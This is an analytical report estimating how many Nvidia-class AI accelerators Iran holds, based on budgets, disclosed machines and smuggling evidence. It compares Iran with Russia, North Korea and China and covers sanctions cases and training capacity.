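- The Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution, a policy body that answers to the supreme leader, reportedly approved 3.5 trillion tomans, or "over 83 million dollars."
- Another report put the initial operating budget at $50 million.
- The Tehran Times reported 50 trillion rials, or some $100 million, for the Iranian year that ended in March 2025.
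- In January 2025 the National Development Fund, which is independent of the government budget, agreed to provide $15.6 million for AI projects at universities and private research centers, and another $100 million in loans.

The dollar values of the first and third sums look too high. A toman is ten rials, so the conversions assume about 420,000 and 500,000 rials to the dollar. A conversion in bne IntelliNews' *Iran launches AI bid to close massive tech gap with Middle East* (2025) implies a market rate of about 833,000 in May 2025. At that rate, the two sums would be worth $42 million and $60 million. The four figures may also include some of the same money. If they don't, they total about $350 million using the reported dollar values.

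All of these figures are far below Iran's stated ambitions. A national roadmap called for $8 billion of investment in AI, and early official statements mentioned $20 billion, according to The National. Recorded Future puts the AI budgets of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia at about $1.2 billion and $2 billion.

The development fund's $115.6 million is the best basis for an estimate because reports state it in dollars and separate the grants from the loans. If an eight-GPU H100 server costs $300,000 abroad and Iranian buyers pay three times that, the whole sum would buy about 128 servers, or roughly 1,030 GPUs.

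Two American university purchases show how much server prices can vary. Texas A&M University paid $45 million for 760 Nvidia GPUs, or about $474,000 for every eight. It bought them as DGX SuperPODs, Nvidia's design for a complete cluster, so the price probably includes switches and storage. The University of Utah spent $2.15 million on ten servers with 80 high-end GPUs, or $215,000 per server, according to the SCI Institute's *U Supercharges AI Computing Power with New GPUs*. Both announcements are undated, and universities often get discounts. The 2026 shortage has made servers more expensive, but a 40 percent increase, like the rise in H100 rental prices early that year, would bring a $300,000 server to $420,000, which is still less than Texas A&M paid for every eight GPUs.

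| Server price abroad | Price to Iran at three times | GPUs for all $115.6 million | GPUs for one-fifth of it | GPUs for the $15.6 million in grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $215,000 | $645,000 | about 1,430 | about 285 | about 195 |
| $300,000 | $900,000 | about 1,030 | about 205 | about 140 |
| $474,000 | $1,420,000 | about 650 | about 130 | about 90 |

The government is very unlikely to have spent the whole sum on GPUs, because AI projects also need money for salaries, software, buildings and ordinary servers. Companies also have to be willing to take the loans, and with the rial falling so fast, a company that earns rials would take a serious risk if it had to repay in dollars. No public source shows how much of the loan money has been borrowed.

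The one-fifth share is an assumption, based on Afshin's statement that "a significant portion" of his office's resources had gone to GPUs. His statement covered the year that ended in March 2025, so much of that money probably came from a different budget. A fifth of the 50 trillion rials reported for that year would have bought about 105 GPUs at the market exchange rate, or 180 at the rate the Tehran Times used. The office also spends on a much smaller scale. In the previous year, it supported 190 projects with six trillion rials ($7.2 million) in total, bne IntelliNews reports. The average project received about $38,000, less than half of what one H100 would cost at three times the normal price.

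Buyers could also get more computing power for their money by choosing older chips. An A100 server cost up to $82,000 on China's black market in 2026. If shipping and a dealer's markup doubled the price, one-fifth of the fund's money would buy about 140 servers, with the computing power of about 350 H100s, compared with 205 in the middle row. Many of the A100s might be worn out, however. Iran could also save money by importing only plug-in cards and building the servers locally.

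### Buyers outside the AI budget

Spending could exceed even $115.6 million, because the armed forces, telecommunications companies and private firms have their own money. If GPU servers at $900,000 each made up 0.5 percent of the military's $2 billion in reported imports since January 2025, the military would have about 90 accelerators, or about 355 if they made up 2 percent. There is no evidence for either share.

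Military claims about AI are a poor guide to how many accelerators Iran has. The Revolutionary Guards' navy has more than 2,600 "AI-enhanced" pieces of equipment, including missiles and drones, according to a Tehran Times report cited by bne IntelliNews. Even if each piece carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, their combined computing power would equal only 26 to 45 H100s.

Private companies probably add less computing power than the military. Recorded Future reports that Iranian startups in all sectors were expected to raise about $28 million in 2025. A tenth of that would buy about 25 accelerators. A data provider identified at least 85 Iranian AI companies, but 60 had no outside funding and 17 had closed. Large companies can pay from their revenue instead. Digikala, Iran's biggest online retailer, was worth about $500 million in August 2024 and could afford a few servers. The telecommunications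 companies could probably afford more, but their spending on GPUs is unknown.

### Counting the known machines

Announced installations give a very low minimum for Iran's AI computing power. Isfahan University of Technology's 16 V100s equal about two H100s. The University of Qom has two A40s, each with a peak 16-bit speed of 149.7 trillion operations a second, according to Montana State University's *Computational Resources*. Together they equal about 0.3 of an H100. Amirkabir University of Technology must have at least one H200, which calculates as fast as an H100. These 19 accelerators add up to about 3.3 H100-equivalents.

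Gaming cards add little to the total. The thesis archive IranDoc used six RTX 3090s in its AI server, according to Jalalimanesh's project summary. Those cards add about 0.4 to the total, and the two RTX 3090s that the Part AI Research Center lent to university researchers add another 0.14. The research institute IPM rents out several kinds of GPU but does not say how many of each it has.

Simorgh would add another 15 to 30 H100-equivalents if it reached its promised speeds with A100s. One eight-GPU H200 server would bring Amirkabir's total to 23 to 38.

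Amirkabir's market share allows a rough check. The university says it has 60 percent of Iran's market for high-performance computing services, including AI services, citing official statistics from the Vice Presidency. If it also had 60 percent of the hardware, all the providers together would have about 40 to 65 H100-equivalents. Each additional eight-GPU H200 server at Amirkabir would raise that total by about 13. But the 60 percent probably refers to sales, and a provider with many ordinary processors can have high sales without many GPUs. The calculation also leaves out machines that owners do not rent out.

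Officials never said how much equipment they had for the government's GPU farms, which is the largest gap in what is known about Iran's computing power. A count of publicly known installations could therefore miss most of the country's accelerators.

### Why seizures don't help

Investigators sometimes estimate the size of an illegal trade by dividing the amount seized by the share they think they catch. If they seized 40 GPUs and thought they caught one in 20, they would estimate that smugglers had shipped 800. This method can't be used for Iran because none of the public cases described in the earlier sections involves accelerators sent there.

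Zero cases could still set an upper limit on shipments if anyone knew the chance of detection. If one in 50 shipments led to a prosecution, the invented rate used earlier, there would probably have been no more than about 150 shipments, or 1,200 GPUs at one eight-GPU server per shipment. If the rate were one in 1,000, the limit would be about 24,000 GPUs. Iran's known AI budget could buy far fewer than that, so the lack of cases doesn't improve the estimate.

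### From 30 to 2,000 H100-equivalents

The table below combines the budget calculations with the count of known machines. It treats newly purchased GPUs as H100s.

| Source | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 20 | 35 | 65 |
| Government purchases | 15 | 205 | 1,430 |
| Military, telecommunications and private buyers | 10 | 115 | 530 |
| War losses | −15 | −100 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | about 250 | about 2,000 |

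The low estimate for universities combines the disclosed accelerators with the smaller estimate for Simorgh. The middle estimate uses the midpoint for Simorgh and adds a full H200 server. The high estimate comes from Amirkabir's market share.

For government purchases, the low case assumes that officials spent a tenth of the $15.6 million in grants on GPUs, and the middle case assumes they spent a fifth of the full $115.6 million. The high case assumes they spent all $115.6 million and paid the lowest server price in the earlier table.

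The figures for other buyers are the least certain. The low case assumes one eight-GPU server and a few gaming cards. The middle case assumes that GPU servers took up 0.5 percent of the military's known import bill and a tenth of the money startups raised. The high case raises the military share to 2 percent and uses the lowest server price. There is no separate figure for telecommunications companies because nothing is known about their purchases.

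The estimate of war losses is also a guess, since nobody has published how many GPUs were destroyed at Sharif University. The low case assumes that all the government's purchases were there, the middle case about half, and the high case none.

The share of the budget spent on GPUs has the largest effect on the total. If the government spent half of the $115.6 million on GPUs and half of those GPUs survived the war, the middle estimate would rise from 250 to about 400. If the government never released the loans and spent a fifth of the grants on GPUs, it would have bought fewer than 30.

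The true number is more likely in the low hundreds than in the thousands. To reach 2,000, the government would have had to spend nearly every announced dollar on servers at a good price, and the military would have had to buy hundreds more. Mohammed Soliman told The National that Iran "can smuggle small batches of legacy chips," which also suggests a small stock. But Soliman gave no number, and the government could have kept a larger purchase secret.

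The middle estimate of Iran's AI computing power is smaller than one 320-GPU H100 cluster in Singapore, and the high estimate is somewhat larger than Denmark's Gefion, which has 1,528 H100s, according to the State of AI Report. A data center with 6,144 B200s opened in neighboring Armenia in August 2026. It has the computing power of about 14,000 H100s, seven times the high estimate for Iran.

### Electricity

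Electricity does not rule out even the high estimate. In Nvidia's own servers, 1,000 H100s draw at most about 1.3 megawatts before cooling, and they may draw somewhat less in practice. A Purdue University cluster has 20 servers with eight H100s each, according to MeriTalk SLG's *Purdue University Powers Next Generation Research with Advanced GPU Clusters*. TOP500's *Gautschi AI* reports that the cluster used 168 kilowatts during its benchmark run, or about 1.05 kilowatts per GPU.

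Data Center Dynamics' *Iran launches its most powerful supercomputer built with black market tech* says Bitcoin miners in Iran were reportedly using 450 megawatts in 2021. A thousand H100s would need about 0.3 percent of that power, which could run about 150,000 mining machines, assuming three kilowatts each. Mining machines contain chips built for one calculation and can't train AI models, but importing that many shows how much hardware Iranian importers can move. Many were Chinese products that sanctions covered less strictly than American chips, so Iran's difficulty getting AI chips probably has more to do with finding sellers and money than with transport.

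Power cuts are a more serious problem than total demand. An owner of 1,000 H100s would need about two megawatts of generators to keep the machines and their cooling running during an outage. Large hospitals normally have generators of that size, but fuel and maintenance would add to the cost. A load of one or two megawatts is also small enough to hide among factories and other data centers, so electricity records would do little to help find a GPU farm.

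### What such a stock can train

The computing needed to train a model is usually measured in total operations. The number of operations a group of GPUs can perform is its peak speed multiplied by the share of that speed it achieves in practice and by the length of the run. A thousand H100s have a combined peak of 989,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days.

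For comparison, most of the Claude models that the US company Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which reports on Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The figure, which Anthropic provided on December 4, 2026, includes the later stages of training, in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. Some of the models used much less, and Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

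| H100s | Operations in 90 days | Time to train GPT-3 | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 × 10²² | 10 months | about 270 years |
| 250 | 8 × 10²³ | 5 weeks | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 days | 8 years |
| 2,000 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 5 days | 4 years |

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. The times in the table assume that all the GPUs are in one place, have fast connections and run without stopping. Iran's GPUs are probably spread among several owners and cities, and most of them could not work together on one model. So the size of Iran's largest cluster matters more for training than its national total.

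With 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a team could train a model with 30 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, if it had that much data. Sharif's researchers worked with 390 million tokens when they developed the national AI platform, less than a forty-thousandth of that amount. A Persian model trained on that much text would have to learn mostly from other languages.

The comparison with Anthropic could make Iran's position look better or worse than it is. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many recent gains came from better training methods, not just more computing power. If those methods spread, a small cluster will be able to train better models than it can now. But Anthropic keeps its methods secret, so an Iranian team would first have to learn or rediscover them. The training figure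 also leaves out the large amounts of computing power Anthropic uses for experiments.

backslashN argues that the disclosure is bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous models may soon need less computing than such agreements would detect. Vladimir Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities require. Nesov guessed that matching one of Anthropic's strongest models of 2026 would still take about 10²⁶ operations, even with the latest methods. At that level, a country with 1,000 H100s would need eight years. If a dangerous model needed only 10²⁵, it would need about ten months. Anthropic has proposed the lower number as a threshold for regulation since June, IT之家 reports, and a 90-day run on 1,000 H100s would still fall below it.

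### Using models from abroad

Iran can use its chips much more effectively by downloading open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. The foreign developer has already paid for most of the training, and an Iranian team can then fine-tune the model by training it a little further on the team's own data.

Part has published six open models, including Persian versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's BERT, according to Recorded Future. Training the smallest Llama 3.1, which has eight billion parameters, further on a billion tokens of Persian would take one H100 about 34 hours at 40 percent of its peak speed. A team with one server of eight H100s could do this in about four hours and try many versions in a month.

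Running a finished model takes even less computing power. Jalalimanesh reports that IranDoc's six gaming cards can run even the 90-billion-parameter Llama Vision. At 16 bits per parameter, that model would need 180 gigabytes of memory, but the cards have only 144 in total, so IranDoc must have used a compressed version or kept part of the model in the computer's slower main memory. Either is good enough for a small institute with few users. The builder chose gaming cards partly to avoid the cost of ready-made AI servers.

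A few hundred GPUs could serve thousands of people at once. Generating one token with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 billion operations. If 250 H100s ran at 10 percent of their peak speed, they would produce about 175,000 tokens a second, enough for nearly 12,000 simultaneous users at 15 tokens a second each. The GPUs could be in different cities, because each small group can run its own copy of the model.

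Larger open models need better hardware, but not much of it. The full DeepSeek model is slightly too big for a server with eight H100s, but one with eight H200s has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory and could run it. If Amirkabir has just one such server, it can offer Iranian customers a model that would have taken 1,000 H100s about three months to train.

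## Iran compared with Russia, North Korea and China

According to customs data, a drug company in Mumbai shipped up to 8,888 AI accelerators to Russia in five months of 2024, more than four times the high estimate for all of Iran. The evidence on North Korea is little more than a list of three old chip models, without quantities. Researchers have estimated the total smuggled into China from court cases, news investigations and a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. The Russian and Chinese evidence concerns data-center accelerators, while the North Korean list also includes a gaming card and a phone processor.

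### Servers from India to Russia

*How a Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*, a Bloomberg investigation by Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), reports that Shreya Life Sciences exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024. Each server holds up to eight accelerators, so the shipments contained at most 8,888. The reporters had specifications for 998 of the servers, all with H100s, which would total 7,984 chips if the servers were full. The other 113 could have had H100s or AMD's competing MI300X.

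TechSpot reports an average price of $260,000 and a total of nearly $300 million. The average is within the range American universities have paid for eight GPUs, so there is no sign of the threefold markup reported for Iran. But the Russian importers may have charged their own customers much more.

Bloomberg used data from ImportGenius and NBD, two companies that compile trade records. A customs declaration typically gives the exporter, the importer, the date, the value and a description of the goods. Customs officers may not have inspected the goods to confirm the description. In this case it is fairly believable, because traders who lie to customs usually want their goods to look cheaper or less sensitive, and declaring them as sanctioned AI servers would do the opposite. Trade data therefore miss servers that other exporters declared as something else.

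Trade records are much less useful for finding end users. The importers were two Russian trading companies, Main Chain and I.S., which could have sold the servers to a bank, a ministry or a weapons designer. They could also have resold some abroad, even to Iran, though there is no evidence that they did.

The US government later confirmed part of the story. On October 30, 2024, it sanctioned Shreya and a Russian importer it called Mein Chein, probably another spelling of Main Chain. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers* (2024) describes the importer as a wholesaler founded in 2023 that offered "turnkey import" services. The announcement also named two more recipients, Silkway and Lanprint, both Russian technology companies already under US sanctions, and confirmed that the goods included advanced AI servers.

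But the Treasury valued Shreya's shipments since 2023 at "tens of millions of dollars," far less than Bloomberg's figure for five months. The Treasury may have counted only the shipments it could link to particular recipients. Shreya did not respond to a request for comment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indian pharm co. exports Dell Technologies' servers to Russia despite intl. restrictions*.

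Procurement contracts are better evidence of who uses the chips, but they usually cover fewer chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. In one contract, a state telecommunications institute bought four A100s for a communications management platform. C4ADS adds that buyers often bury GPUs in large orders for many products.

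### Russia's known clusters

Russia's best-documented AI clusters date from 2021, the year before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Three belong to the search company Yandex and one to Sber, the country's largest bank.

| Cluster | Owner | A100s | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 1,592 | 500 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 1,096 | 350 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 1,088 | 340 |
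| Christofari Neo | Sber | more than 700 | at least 220 |

The figures come from Yandex's *Supercomputers*, ICT.Moscow's *Lyapunov* (2021) and *Galushkin* (2021), and Data Center Dynamics' *Sberbank launches the most powerful supercomputer in Russia*. Together the four clusters equal about 1,400 H100s, so the Shreya shipments could have added six times their combined computing power.

Adding the four clusters to the Shreya servers gives about 9,400 to 10,300 H100-equivalents. This assumes that the customs descriptions were accurate, that the servers stayed in Russia and that the 2021 machines still work. Russia's real total could be much higher, since the figure includes shipments from only one exporter over five months.

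Public rankings might not reveal any newer Russian clusters, because owners submit their own results and a Russian company with smuggled H100s has good reason not to. Galushkin fell from 36th place in the world in November 2021 to 134th in June 2026 as other owners installed faster machines (TOP500, 2026). The State of AI Report index lists no clusters in Iran, but it also lists none in mainland China or Russia, even though Yandex published the size of its machines, so Iran's absence is even less informative.

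More recent reports suggest that Russian companies still get Nvidia hardware, but don't show how much. Sokolov reports in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* that the Russian manufacturer Delta Computers introduced a server in December 2025 that holds up to 20 H200s. The company's founder had admitted in May 2025 that "for now, we are on foreign chips." The server's data sheet doesn't show that anyone has bought one with all 20 chips, but a manufacturer would be unlikely to design a server around chips its customers could not get.

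Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said in May 2026 that he hoped to run the bank's GigaChat model on Chinese chips, Reuters reported. Sber would have to compete with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba for Huawei's Ascend 950.

### North Korea's older chips

The most specific evidence about North Korean hardware comes from the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean state think tank. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update* (2026), INSS found that North Korea was using Nvidia's Tesla P100 and GeForce RTX 2070 and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820 for AI development and military applications. It said North Korea obtained export-controlled graphics cards through illicit networks in countries such as China.

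The P100 is a data-center accelerator from 2016, the RTX 2070 is a gaming card from 2018, and the Snapdragon 820 is a phone processor from around 2016. Matching one H100 would take nearly 50 P100s or about 30 RTX 2070s. No published count exists for any of the three chips, so they can't be converted into a national total.

The June 2026 findings followed up on a November 2025 INSS study, according to NK News' *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities*. *North Korea weaponizes banned GPU to steal more crypto*, crypto.news' account of the earlier study, calls the gaming card an "RTX 2700." Nvidia never sold a card with that name, so the digits are probably in the wrong order.

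The list may also understate North Korea's hardware. If INSS took the models from scientific papers, the list shows what academic laboratories were using when they did the work, often a year or more before publication. A military or hacking unit could have better hardware and would not publish its specifications.

38 North, a website that specializes in North Korea, has studied the country's AI research mainly through published papers. Its *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) suggested that sanctions might be obstructing hardware purchases and warned that any assessment of current capabilities would be extremely speculative. A second 38 North study, *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), searched for technical AI terms in papers with North Korean authors. That method can identify research topics and foreign collaborators, but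 it can't show how many GPUs the country has.

North Koreans can also use computers abroad. Data Center Dynamics' *Think tank warns North Korea could use public cloud providers* reports a warning from 38 North that cloud computing lets them do without specialized hardware. The country also sends out IT workers who take remote jobs under false identities. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes one who used a language model to answer questions during an interview with an AI company. About 20 other companies contacted the same worker that day about AI jobs. A worker who gets such a job might be able to use the employer's GPUs without any chip entering North Korea.

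Official monitoring of North Korean sanctions evasion weakened in 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that investigated it. The panel's successor, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, is a group of governments outside the UN. The team estimated that North Korea stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, the Institute for the Study of War reports. One percent of that would buy about 22 H100 servers at $900,000 each, the price used earlier for Iran. North Korea could therefore afford a small modern cluster, but there is no public evidence that it has one.

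### Epoch AI's estimate for China

The US restricts chip exports to China but has no general embargo on the country, so Chinese companies can legally buy ordinary servers and many American chips, and they use the black market for restricted accelerators. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. The figures exclude foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent.

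The estimate starts with 12 cases from indictments and news investigations. They range from a college student with six A100s to a scheme involving about 80,000 GPUs in Supermicro servers. If every allegation were true and every missing chip had reached China, the total would be about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of it, and both are uncertain:

- US prosecutors say people linked to Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which diverted most of them to China. The indictment specifically says that $510 million worth arrived. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion did.
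- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch assumes that anywhere from none to all of the missing 50,000 went to China.

Epoch then reduces the total to account for false or exaggerated reports and increases it to account for smuggling that nobody has detected. A simplified version of the calculation, using midpoints, looks like this:

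| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Add up all 12 cases | 282,000 |
| Take the middle of the range for Supermicro and Megaspeed | about 190,000 |
| Assume that 80 percent of the reported quantity is accurate | about 150,000 |
| Assume that the known cases are 25 percent of all smuggling | about 610,000 |

Epoch's computer model repeats the calculation many times with random values from each range, and its median for this part is about 530,000. The detection rate affects the result most. The simplified result would be 1.5 million with a rate of 10 percent and 190,000 with a rate of 80 percent.

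The 25 percent detection rate is an educated guess. Epoch chose it partly because investigators detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud, but chip smugglers may be easier or harder to catch. Epoch argues that smuggled chips are more likely to be detected than drugs because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent.

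As a check, Epoch also estimated chip sales by dealers inside China. It multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the estimated number of chips each sold per year (204 to 12,000), then added an allowance for companies that import chips without a dealer. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

The similar results are encouraging, but the two methods are not fully independent because some cases appear in both. Epoch also took much of the dealer calculation from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and an analyst at ChinaTalk used the same study to reach a total of 452,000. Because of this overlap, the three estimates support one another less than they would if they were independent.

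A more recent indictment may lower the total, because it suggests that two cases Epoch counted separately could overlap. *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that on December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a Chinese businessman to the Supermicro case and said the defendants had obtained servers for Megaspeed, among others. If all the missing Megaspeed GPUs were also in the Supermicro total, the documented cases would add up to about 171,000 GPUs and the simplified estimate would fall to about 430,000. The overlap could be much smaller, because earlier reports said Megaspeed got its hardware from Nvidia and another supplier.

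### A smuggling case in Texas

A smaller case is better established because the defendant pleaded guilty. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, admitted agreeing to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s for about $160 million through his shell company, Hao Global. The Wire China describes how the scheme worked.

In October 2024, Hsu ordered 60 eight-GPU boards from Lenovo, a large Chinese computer maker, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier flew the boards from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong.

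Hsu named a false customer in Thailand for a second order, 300 boards worth $55.6 million. Export officers stopped the first shipment in Atlanta in February 2025. The smugglers then sent chips to warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with the invented brand name "SANDKYAN." Prosecutors say the group declared the goods as "adapters" and exported them to Canada, probably on their way to China.

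Acting on a tip, agents removed the GPUs from a New Jersey warehouse. The smugglers thought someone had stolen the chips and paid a $1 million ransom into an account the government controlled. Two other men charged in the case pleaded not guilty.

Epoch counts 1,776 H100s as having reached China in this case, about a quarter of the planned purchases. Although the scheme largely failed, it moved seven times as many accelerators as the middle estimate for Iran.

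### The four countries side by side

The totals below measure different things. Iran's is an estimate of all the chips it has, Russia's covers only documented chips, and China's covers only smuggled ones.

| Country | H100-equivalents | Date | Kind of evidence | Main route | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | About 250 (30 to 2,000) | December 2026 | Budgets, disclosed machines and assumptions | Unknown for accelerators | Low |
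| Russia | At least about 9,400 documented | Clusters from 2021, shipments from 2024 | Company announcements and trade records | India in 2024; current route unknown | Medium for the documented chips; total unknown |
| North Korea | Unknown | Chip models reported in 2025 and 2026 | A South Korean think tank's findings | Illicit networks in countries such as China | Medium for the models; quantity unknown |
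| China | 660,000 smuggled (290,000 to 1.6 million) | End of 2025 | Indictments, journalism and a statistical model | Southeast Asia | Medium to low |

Chinese smugglers began looking to Europe after new license requirements disrupted shipments to Southeast Asia, according to *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026). Iranian buyers could then have to compete with Chinese ones for any European dealer willing to accept a false end user.

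### Why the totals differ so much

Money explains much of the gap between Iran and Russia. In five months, Russian importers spent about two and a half times as much on Shreya servers as the $115.6 million that Iran's development fund offered for AI in grants and loans. Chinese companies can spend far more. But money doesn't explain North Korea's case well, because its stolen cryptocurrency could pay for many servers if its leaders wanted them more than fuel and weapons.

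Russia could also buy from a large trading partner that did not enforce American or European sanctions. Shreya's exports were legal under India's trade rules, according to TechSpot, so the company didn't need to hide the shipments from Indian customs. Iran had a similar route through Dubai traders until the UAE halted trade in August 2026. It had that route for years but apparently bought far fewer accelerators than Russia, so access to such a trading partner can't fully explain the difference.

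A 2017 UN Security Council resolution, which both China and Russia voted for, bans exports of machinery and electrical equipment, including computers, to North Korea. A Chinese dealer who ships a GPU server there violates a ban that Beijing has officially accepted. The UN measures against Iran are much narrower, and Beijing rejects their reinstatement.

Reselling restricted chips is legal inside China, according to Epoch, so dealers there have little to fear from the police. Traders advertise openly, and Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) calls the trade "just a market." It also found independent shops that salvage parts from broken boards, which helps keep smuggled GPUs working. People who buy the chips in the United States, like Hsu, face the greatest legal risk.

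The US can sanction foreign companies that sell to Russia or Iran, but it often does so only after the goods have arrived. The Treasury sanctioned Shreya about two months after the last shipments in Bloomberg's data. The company was still sanctioned at the end of 2025, according to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*. However, OFAC said Americans could continue authorized trade in medicine with it, so the sanctions exempted part of its main business.

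Of the four countries, only China makes large numbers of its own accelerators, but it is far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia in 2028 to have 11 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei's chips would then provide about a hundredth of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Sokolov writes that Russia hopes to master 28-nanometer chipmaking by 2030. That technology dates from 2011 and is several generations too old for a chip like the H100. Neither Iran nor North Korea is close to making its own data-center GPUs.

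The size of an import order also depends on whether the buyer has somewhere to run the hardware. At about 10 kilowatts each, the 1,111 servers sent to Russia could draw 11 megawatts before cooling, about nine times the power of Yandex's three clusters combined. Use of cloud GPUs in Russia rose 507 percent in a year, according to a cloud provider's study cited in ServerNews' *Спрос на GPU-инфраструктуру в России за год взлетел в шесть раз* (2026). But Russian companies have halted 38 data center projects in three years, Xpert.Digital reports, so finding space for such an order may be getting harder.

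China has many data centers that can absorb smuggled chips, but the size of each delivery still matters. The AI policy analyst Lennart Heim told The Wire China that schemes like Hsu's were unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or more GPUs that the most advanced AI needs, though he thought they could supply smaller clusters to research institutes and military users. The smaller scale is the relevant one for Iran. The middle estimate of its stock, 250 H100s, would fit in about 32 servers, which one ordinary data center could house, so a lack of buildings probably isn't what has kept the stock small.
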